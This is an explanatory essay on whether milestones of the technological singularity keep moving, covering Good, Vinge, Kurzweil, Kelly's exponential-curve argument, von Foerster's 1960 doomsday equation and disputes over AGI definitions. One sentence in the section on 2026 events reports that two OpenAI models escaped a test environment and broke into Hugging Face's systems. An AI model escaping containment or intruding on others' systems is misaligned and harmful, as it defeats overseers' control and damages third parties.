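# Do the milestones of the technological singularity keep moving?

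## The claim that singularity milestones keep moving

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists adopted it for the centre of a black hole, and writers on technology applied it to history. Since the 1980s, some of those writers have described achievements that would show that the singularity is near or already here. A milestone is an achievement named in advance as such a sign, and its criterion is the stated condition for judging whether anyone has reached it.

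A common complaint is that whenever engineers reach a singularity milestone, people say the real threshold is the next one. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what the threshold was supposed to be, and the people who shaped the idea of the singularity had different thresholds in mind.

### Three different events

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about how technology kept changing faster. This suggested the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark was not tied to any particular invention. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

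The statistician I. J. Good introduced superhuman minds into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

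In a 2007 passage reproduced in the online essay *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the runaway as a process in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, stays constant, one initial improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + k³ + … improvements in all. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the growth continues until something physical stops it. AI that helps engineers build better AI is therefore not enough for Good's event, since k may be only 0.3.

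*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own writings, dates his first use of the idea in print to January 1983. Vinge kept Good's machine but shifted the emphasis to what people can know. Vinge's paper describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", because life after it would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Each had to produce intelligence greater than human. Without that, Vinge wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

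*The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), describes the singularity as a period, rather than a moment, of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so that the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. In his account, growth never becomes infinite and looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their minds. Most people would not remain unenhanced, because his singularity includes the merger of human thinking with technology. Kurzweil also believed that we can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that our old models must be discarded.

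Yudkowsky sorted these views into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). The schools overlap, and a person can accept parts of all three, but the event one school describes could happen without the others. Decades of very fast growth without any superhuman mind would come close to Kurzweil's singularity and would be Vinge's glut. A machine could meet Good's definition even if its makers could still roughly predict its next actions. Some communities have picked one meaning. The forum LessWrong, for example, mostly uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

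### The argument from four stages

The suspicion that the threshold keeps moving is at least as old as Vinge's paper. Some accuse enthusiasts of pushing back the date, while others accuse sceptics of raising the standard. Vinge acknowledged a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and responded by committing to a date range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil complained that as long as AI falls short in some area, sceptics will point to that area as a permanent bastion of human superiority.

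Jonathan Robinson puts the complaint bluntly in *The Singularity Is Not an Event*, a post on a company blog: "Each time, we moved the goalposts." When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people replied that chess has fixed rules and can be won by brute force. When another program beat a Go champion in 2016, they replied that Go is still a board game.

A broader version of the claim goes beyond AI and lists four stages: atomically precise manufacturing, self-replicating products, genome editing, and the merging of humans with computers. No single author seems to have combined all four into one argument, but each appears in the literature on the singularity.

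The first two stages both trace back to the "assembler", a device the engineer Eric Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* (1986). It would be a few billionths of a metre across and could build objects, including copies of itself, with control over single atoms. According to an account quoted in Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, this felt very much like science fiction in the mid-1980s. By 2005 Kurzweil expected manufacturing devices of this kind in the 2020s, able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating devices built molecule by molecule were a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he answered that the rate was doubling every decade, so people would reach what he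 called this "milestone" in twenty-five years.

*3 reasons to believe the singularity is near* names the gene-editing tool CRISPR as one of the signs. According to the article, questions about designer babies used to be mostly science fiction and are becoming real "as we hurtle toward singularity". Of the four, the joining of humans with computers has the strongest basis in earlier accounts of the singularity, since it is one of Vinge's routes and part of Kurzweil's definition.

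In its strongest form, the argument from these stages is that each one looks like a break in history from a distance, because nobody can picture ordinary life after it. But each stage arrives in pieces, as a laboratory result, then an expensive product, then a cheap one, and people adjust to each piece before the next arrives. If the stage looked like the threshold because it was strange, it no longer looks like one by the time it is complete. People then treat a later stage, which is still strange, as the threshold. If the technology writer Kevin Kelly is right that an exponential curve seems about to shoot upward whatever date it is viewed from, that later stage will also seem close. "The singularity" would then mean whatever comes next, and no achievement could ever count as its arrival.

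Milestones can move even when everyone argues in good faith and the technology succeeds. Sam Altman, writing as chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described and welcomed this process in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that people very quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it can write a beautiful novel, and from being amazed that it can write a small program to wondering when it can create a whole company. He summarized the pattern as "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. Altman took this fading of wonder as what the singularity feels like from inside, but a critic can take it as proof that "singularity" has no fixed meaning.

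The weakest part of the argument is its first step, which assumes that all four stages were once thresholds. The writers who discussed these stages often gave them a smaller role. Vinge treated biology and human-computer links as ways of reaching superhuman intelligence, so a brain implant that restores movement to a paralysed patient does join human and computer but does not change his criterion. Kurzweil described changing genes as a slower and far more limited version of what machines would do to their own programs. In his book, only the merger of people with their technology is plainly part of the singularity itself, and even there he counted the neural implants of 2005 as only a start.

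### Four kinds of movement

Talk of moving goalposts covers at least four different things that a person can do with a milestone.

- Raising the bar means demanding more than the original criterion once someone has met it or nearly met it. A critic who asked a machine for one beautiful paragraph, got it, and now insists on a novel has raised the bar.
- Lowering the bar means declaring a milestone reached by a weaker criterion than the original. A person who accepted Good's definition, and then announces the ultraintelligent machine because a program outdoes people at writing code, has lowered it.
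- Postponing the date means keeping the criterion and moving the predicted year later. Someone who expected Good's machine before 2000, and in 2001 expects the same machine by 2030, has postponed the date.
- Replacing the criterion means putting a different kind of achievement in the place of the one first named. Someone who used to wait for people to merge with computers, and now waits for an AI that redesigns itself, has replaced the criterion.

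These changes should be judged differently. A forecaster who postpones a date has openly made an ordinary error, and anyone can check the new date when it comes. Sceptics have a motive to raise the standard for a milestone, because that hides a success, and enthusiasts have a motive to lower it to hide a failure. Replacing one milestone with another is the hardest change to judge, because there may be no common scale for comparing the difficulty of the two achievements.

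### What would count as evidence

A case supports the claim that singularity milestones keep moving only if someone named a milestone and its criterion in advance, engineers met that criterion, and whoever set it then replaced it with a harder one.

The first condition guards against hindsight, since it is easy to say of any striking invention that people once thought it would change everything. If the second fails, the stage has not arrived, and people still waiting for it have not changed the milestone, though they may have changed its date. The third matters most, because a group can seem to raise its demands when none of its members has. This could happen if ten critics each had a fixed view of what would impress them, with three accepting a win at chess, three a win at Go, and four a good novel. After a machine wins at chess, the first three stop objecting, and the remaining seven all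 ask for something harder. After a win at Go, the remaining four ask for a novel. Anyone who listens only to the objections hears the demand rise twice, although none of the ten has changed their mind. Robinson's "we" could describe this group as easily as one whose members really did shift, and the only way to tell is to follow named people or institutions over time.

Events in 2026 show how much depends on that condition. In late July Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the remark and defined the singularity as the point at which technology can improve itself. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk also declared the singularity under way. Others rejected the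 claim, using different criteria. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. Experts in University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objected that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had more modestly placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

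In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the claimants had defined the term. He tried several definitions, including Good's machine and Kurzweil's merger, and concluded that AI had met none of them. For Good's, he used a list of tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier, so at least that threshold had not moved. The replies come from several people who use different thresholds, some of them decades old, though a reader who saw only the headlines might think the sceptics had moved a single threshold just as AI crossed it.

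Altman's statements look more like a real case, because they come from one person. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". The event has gone from present to imminent, as it would if he had raised the bar. But Altman attached no criterion to any of the three remarks, and Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold to use instead. Altman may have changed what he requires, or only how he phrases it.

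## Why a singularity can look near at every date

The singularity can seem near year after year, even to a person whose idea of it never changes. Kelly explained how this happens in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium. He reposted it in 2026 because many people still believed they were living through a singularity, which he considers "an ongoing illusion".

### The view along an exponential curve

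Kelly's argument concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the quantity at time t is e^(kt), where k sets the speed, then s years later it is

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · e^(kt).

The factor e^(ks) does not depend on t, so moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by a constant. Rescaling the vertical axis cancels that constant, so all stretches of the same length have the same shape.

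If a quantity doubles every ten years, a chart of its history has the same shape whenever it is drawn. A chart drawn in 1920 shows the quantity at half its present level ten years earlier, a quarter twenty years earlier and an eighth thirty years earlier, so the line is almost flat for most of the page and turns up at the right-hand edge. A chart drawn in 2020 has an identical line, with numbers 1,024 times larger. Forecasts also look the same at every date. In forty years the quantity will be 16 times its present level, so a chart that includes those years shows the present near the bottom and the steep part in the decades to come. Philip Winston, whose drawings Kelly added to the essay, extended one such curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the point that had looked vertical became part of the flat section.

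The bend in an exponential curve comes from the scale of the chart, so it cannot show when a singularity will happen.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly also attacked "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book that plots major shifts in biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step stands for a tenfold change. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the gaps between events shrink as the events get more recent.

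A logarithmic axis of years before the present never reaches the present, because it runs from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10, 1, a tenth of a year and so on. Suppose the gap after each event is half that event's age. An event 100 years ago was then followed by another 50 years later, and an event ten years ago by another five years later. The gaps shrink to zero at exactly the date the chart's author counts from, whatever that date is.

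The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended it and concluded, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kelly argued that even a chart drawn by Benjamin Franklin (who died in 1790) in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

That last claim is only true if Franklin chose his own events. Suppose Kurzweil's events came 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years before 2000. Franklin would have placed the first event 6,200 years before 1800, with a gap of 3,200 years after it, and the second-to-last event 200 years before 1800, with a gap of 200. As a share of the event's age, the gap grows from about half to the whole, so his line would have levelled off as it approached his own time. To make it run straight down to 1800, he would have had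 to add recent events that mattered in 1800 but that a later author would leave out.

He might well have added them, since people tend to remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A list with steadily fewer events further back in time gives a straight line on this chart even if history has not sped up. To address the suspicion that he had picked points to suit his case, Kurzweil drew a second chart from fifteen other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and Carl Sagan, and again got roughly a straight line. This answers a charge of personal bias, but it does not help if all fifteen sources favour the recent past.

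### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". In his view, a straight line can be extended only if the chart has an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic quantity axis, and only after checking that the growth will not reach a limit. He added that the log-log charts were meant only to show that evolution had accelerated. This is a fair defence, but it means that the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" cannot be used to predict when the singularity will happen.

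Kurzweil's main answer was that Kelly had misread the metaphor. The singularity of human history resembles the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and nothing needs to become infinite there. Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". But he argued that a doubling matters more when it starts from a higher level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million computers, and the consequences were far greater.

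This does answer Kelly's mathematical argument. The curve has the same shape at every date, but it reaches any given level only once. If a quantity doubles every ten years and stands at 1 in 2000, it passes 1,000 in about 2100, whether someone charts it in 1950 or in 2050. Kurzweil used at least one such level, 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the computing power needed to recreate the functions of every region of the human brain.

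Kurzweil also had a measurable level for the singularity itself. In his 2005 book he set its date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in that one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. But he left this level out of his reply to Kelly and relied on the much vaguer event horizon. In the Arpanet example, people can identify the important doublings only in hindsight. A limit on foresight also moves forward as time passes, unlike a black hole's horizon, which does not retreat as a traveller approaches. If people can picture life at most thirty years ahead, the limit was 1950 for someone in 1920 and 2050 for someone in 2020. If the singularity is a limit of this kind, Kelly is right again, for a reason unrelated to exponentials. Kurzweil's singularity stays fixed only where he defines it by something people can measure.

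### Change seen from inside

Kelly's essay also claims that people living through a transition to a new level cannot see it. He suggests that the growth from a few neurons to a mind would look to a single neuron like the steady arrival of more neurons. He thinks the first speakers of language did not notice its arrival either, and imagines a caveman who fails to convince his friends that they are talking. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new took shape, until people slowly realised that it had been there for a while.

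This fits badly with his first argument, that the singularity is a phantom, because here a real change happens and people miss it. A reader of Kelly's repost pressed this point, objecting that the mathematics shows that no rate of growth along the curve is special, whereas a phase transition is a change in the rules. Water, for instance, turns to ice at a definite temperature even if it cools at a steady pace.

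If Kelly is right about perception, people could pass a milestone without noticing and keep waiting for it, even though nobody had moved it. But his evidence consists of analogies, and language probably took many lifetimes to develop. A faster transition might be easier to notice. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) compares how long the human population needed to grow by a factor of 2.7 in two periods. Some ten thousand years ago it needed about 2,800 years, so individuals hardly noticed any change in their lifetimes. At the growth rate of the late twentieth century, it would need about 64 years, or roughly one lifetime.

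### Growth with an end date

An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date. A hyperbola does:

N = C/(T − t).

Here N is the growing quantity, t the date, C a constant and T the end date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Each doubling of N takes half the time remaining before T. If N has doubled by date t′, then C/(T − t′) = 2C/(T − t), so T − t′ = (T − t)/2. With 64 years to go, successive doublings take 32, 16, 8 and 4 years, and so on, with infinitely many fitting into the 64 years.

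On a hyperbola, each date has a different growth rate. The yearly rate, as a share of N, is 1/(T − t), so anyone who knows it can work out the time left. Growth of 2 per cent a year means 50 years to go, and growth of 10 per cent means ten. Kelly's argument therefore fails for this kind of growth. It even fails for the chart he attacked, because the chart's gaps shrink in proportion to the time left, which is characteristic of a hyperbola. The chart's flaw is that it takes its end date from the axis instead of the data.

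### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous attempt to get an end date from data used world population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suspected that humans are an exception to the usual assumption that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive, and growth per person may rise with numbers. If growth per person is proportional to the population N, total growth is N²/C a year, which gives the hyperbola above.

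The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and removed any that seemed merely to repeat another. They let the data set the constant, the end date and the power of the time remaining. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

A power of exactly 1 would give a pure hyperbola. Over nearly two thousand years, the formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

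The paper's full title was *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the end date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also asked how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These estimates converge on one year as it approaches, whereas the date in Kelly's mirage moves later as time passes.

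The paper forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for the previous two thousand years, a condition stated in its subtitle. Its last part calls for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls from discussing the paper with von Foerster that he meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that projecting the past forward is hopeless when people can adapt. Rocha was writing a week before the predicted date, when such a defence was convenient, but the 1960 text supports his account.

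### What happened instead

The formula predicted the world's population well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The formula stayed accurate after that partly because it had started too low. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and it did not overtake the real figure until the 1990s.

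After that, the formula quickly diverged from the actual population. For the start of 2023 it gives about 47 billion people, but the actual number that year was 8.06 billion. According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the population took 121 years to go from one billion to two, 48 years to reach four billion in 1974, and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022. On the hyperbola, that last doubling should have taken about 26 years. Exponential growth gives equal doubling times, and by 2022 the population was already growing more slowly than exponentially.

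The reason was that people had fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. This criticism is right about the equation but less fair to the paper, which had called for halving the birth rate. By Hart's figures, the rate fell from 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16, and the average woman now has 2.2 children, down from five. This decline amounted to the paper's "peoplo-stat", though it came mostly from the decisions of individual families.

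When the date came, commentators treated the forecast as a plain failure. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called it "dead wrong", and Hart announced on the eve that humanity had averted doomsday. Neither proposed a later date. The forecast specified a quantity, a formula and a year, so it was hard to dispute whether it had come true.

### Later fits and later dates

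Yakovenko had already reworked the calculation with better data. He plotted 1/N instead of the population N, which turns the hyperbola into a straight line, 1/N = (T − t)/C, that reaches zero at the end date T. The population figures from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 growth followed a slower curve, so the pattern does not cover the two thousand years that von Foerster's group had assumed.

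After 2000 the points rise above the line and turn away from zero. Since no population can be infinite, Yakovenko replaced the formula with N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is a time fitted to the data. The new curve is close to the old hyperbola far from T, but it reaches a maximum of C/τ at T and then declines. With τ at 32 years, the fit predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030.

That prediction already looks doubtful. DeGeurin gives the population in October 2026 as about 8.3 billion, above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures that run slightly below those of the United Nations. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the decline could come a decade or two later than 2030 and argues that this would not alter his main findings, but that argument does not extend to a delay of half a century.

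Yakovenko's account of earlier work shows that the data only loosely constrain the date. Johansen and Sornette tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the figures up to 2000 and got powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers all three close enough to 1 to be consistent with a hyperbola. He arrived at 2030 only by using the figures after 2000 and choosing a particular way to round off the peak.

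A fit to measures of AI is even less reliable. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each and looked for the end date that gave the best fit. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as the end date moved further away, which makes a hyperbola almost a straight line. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date, a Tuesday in 2034.

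Pedersen reports all this and calls the exercise "unhinged". Without the paper count, the date moves to the edge of whatever range the computer searches, but leaving out any other series changes nothing. When Pedersen corrected three wrong exam scores in February 2026, the date stayed the same to the millisecond. Pedersen concluded that human attention is accelerating while the machines improve at a constant rate. The claim about attention is a reasonable reading of the paper count, but the claim about the machines does not follow. Exam scores cannot rise above 100 per cent, so they would flatten even if the models were improving ever faster. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that series means exponential growth.

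### Re-estimates and moved milestones

Pedersen's 2034 date is for a different quantity from von Foerster's, so it does not postpone von Foerster's prediction. Listed together, though, the years 2026, 2030 and 2034 could look like a single singularity being pushed back four years at a time.

Moving the date from 2026 to 2030 is an ordinary re-estimate. Yakovenko used the same quantity and almost the same formula with 65 more years of data, and his date falls inside the margin that the 1960 paper gave. But he also changed the criterion from infinite population to maximum population. He says so openly and has an excellent reason, but a peak in 2030 would not confirm the 1960 forecast, because population would then shrink, which is close to the opposite of what the formula implied.

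The physicist Sergei Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the yearly increase in population would peak around 2007. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza later changed the year to 2000, after the increase had already peaked. The new date may well have described the past better, but it could no longer count as a successful forecast.

Fitting a hyperbola to exponential growth can produce a singularity date that keeps receding, even if each estimate is made honestly. On a hyperbola, the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. In exponential growth that rate is constant, so the estimated time left never changes. For a quantity that doubles every ten years, it is always 14.4 years, so a forecast made in 2000 would give 2014 and one made in 2020 would give 2034. For the human population, with 48-year doublings, it is 69 years, which gives 2043 for a forecast made in 1974 and 2091 for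 one made in 2022. All four forecasts would use the same criterion and the latest data available. Comparing successive forecasts can reveal the error, because if the estimated time left does not shrink as the years pass, the growth is not hyperbolic and the predicted date is meaningless.

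## When changing a milestone is justified

If someone names a milestone and asks for something harder once engineers reach it, they have moved the milestone, but they may be right to do so.

### Milestones as proxies

Most milestones are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something people care about but cannot measure directly. Chess, for example, mattered to AI researchers because people who play it well are intelligent, and few of them wanted a chess champion for its own sake.

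In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains why skill at a task works as a proxy for intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which could have served for many other skills too. A chess program can play just as well because its designers gave it that one skill. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence in a machine only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. Some writers complain of an "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In Chollet's view, these writers credit the program with the intelligence of its designers.

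Only people who treated chess as a proxy can use this argument. In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". A chess program counts as AI under that definition, however it works. Anyone who accepted Minsky's definition before the machine won and switched to Chollet's afterwards has changed the criterion.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, treat the need for revision as a defect. They want a test that stays valid as technology and knowledge change. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that revision may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is, since flawless conversation and translation once looked like certain signs of it. Both views can be right, because replacing a test may be justified even though the need to replace it shows that the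 test was poor.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a pass should change someone's mind. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A tester thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that a system is general, meaning able to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. A general system would pass the test with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.2. After a pass, the probability that the system is general is

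(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33.

The tester then discovers that narrow systems also pass with probability 0.9. The calculation becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1.

The pass was worth nothing as evidence, and the tester is right to look for another test.

A pass can be a reason to suspect the test. Suppose the tester had reached 0.2 by averaging two possibilities. With probability 0.875 the test was sound, and narrow systems would pass with probability 0.1. With probability 0.125 it had a loophole, and they would pass with probability 0.9. A pass then raises the probability of a loophole from 0.125 to 0.42, while the probability that the system is general rises to 0.33 as before. It is therefore reasonable to trust a test less just after a machine has passed it, even before anyone has studied how the machine did it.

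An honest tester should then look for a loophole and be ready for either result. Finding one returns the probability that the system is general to 0.1, while ruling one out raises it to 0.5.

Someone who had called the test sufficient cannot use this defence. They had claimed that no narrow system could pass, which implies that a system that passes is general with probability 1. They can admit that this claim was mistaken, but it would be evasive to say that the test was only ever a clue.

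It also doesn't help someone who never updates after a pass. At the original rates, passes on three independent tests would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.91. To stay at 0.1, a person must show that all three tests were worthless as evidence. A single discovery might be enough, such as finding the answers to all three in the system's training data, but the person can't just assume it.

### Signs of honest and evasive revision

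The easiest thing to check is whether an objection was made before the milestone was reached. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by two groups. One expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, while the other, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected gradual change. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every benchmark (standard test) that the leading laboratories were reporting when the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor added that even superhuman scores on a programming benchmark would not mean that AI could replace software engineers. If they repeat this after AI achieves such scores, they will not have moved the milestone. A critic who first raises the objection at that point has a weaker case, though the objection may still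 be correct.

A good revision also explains how a system could meet the old criterion without having the ability it was meant to test. Other people can check this explanation, perhaps by changing the questions so that the suspected shortcut no longer works. The objection "it is only pattern-matching" could be made about any system that passes, so it does not explain how a particular one did.

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay by a university teacher, borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos between changes to a theory that lead to new predictions and changes that only protect it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe had added small circles to the planets' paths to fit awkward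 observations, but these additions predicted nothing new. On this view, critics of AI may drop an old criterion if they replace it with a new test or prediction, but they are evading if they only add another reason why the machine does not count.

The essay presents Chollet's ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which each version targets stated abilities, as a model of honest revision. But it also predicts that the next milestone will probably not be the final one. Designers can keep finding puzzles that current machines fail, and unless they say how much a pass would change their minds, the series could go on forever without any pass counting in a machine's favour.

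Sometimes a near miss reveals a condition that people had held all along. The same essay describes a student with close friends known only through text online, who was asked whether an AI companion could be the same kind of friend. The student realised that these friends had an unspoken expectation of meeting if one of them travelled near the other, and that it would hurt if a friend came nearby and didn't get in touch. This condition looks genuine because it already applied to humans, whereas a condition that critics apply only to machines deserves more suspicion.

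Who gains from a change also matters. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes auditing each definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, by asking who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Whoever sets the definition decides when anyone can announce AGI, and that announcement can move company valuations and trigger regulation. A financial interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though it does not make the definition wrong.

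### Why disputes grow near the threshold

People can also begin to disagree about a definition when nobody has changed their mind. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a vague destination is clear from afar but disputed on arrival. Travellers leaving Paris for the Alps, for example, agree on the direction. At the first hills, one says they have arrived, another insists on snow, and a third will accept only the top of Mont Blanc. They may have meant different places from the start, but the difference did not matter in Paris. One would therefore expect arguments over definitions to grow near a real threshold.

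The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, also writing in 2026, similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People coined the term in the early 2000s to contrast it with narrow systems that filtered spam or read postcodes, and any of the definitions would do for that purpose. Toner adds that the definitions are no longer interchangeable because AI abilities are "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, so a system can meet one definition long before it meets another. She points to serious people who declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

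The word "singularity" now causes the same trouble. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 477* that although "we all may quibble over the details", we are evidently in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, 2026). His claim can be right or wrong only if those details include a criterion for what counts as the singularity.

Growing argument is still only weak evidence that a threshold is near. People may argue more because more of them have joined the debate, or because more money depends on the answer. Aguilera Briones instead attributes the dispute to definitions that measure different things and express different values, so better evidence about machines may never settle it. He used five families of definition to judge the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the family based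 on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date.

If Irving is right, the argument should fade once machines satisfy even the strictest definition, just as nobody on top of Mont Blanc doubts that they are in the Alps. But the argument could continue if Aguilera Briones is right, because people would still disagree about which abilities matter.

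Toner proposes replacing "AGI" with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This changes the criterion, but she does it openly and explains what was wrong with the old one. For AI well beyond today's, she accepts the word "superintelligence", which is also vague but still useful because such AI is far enough away. By her reasoning, the word will also stop being useful as AI gets closer to that level.

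### Rao's countercharge

Some sceptics think the believers are the ones who shift their claims. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the technology writer Venkatesh Rao accuses believers of a motte-and-bailey, in which they make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and later return to the bold one. In his account, the modest claims are about AI's particular successes and the bold claim is about general intelligence. He compares expecting these successes to lead to general intelligence with expecting ever better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine. When sceptics reject that inference, he says, believers accuse them of moving the goalposts.

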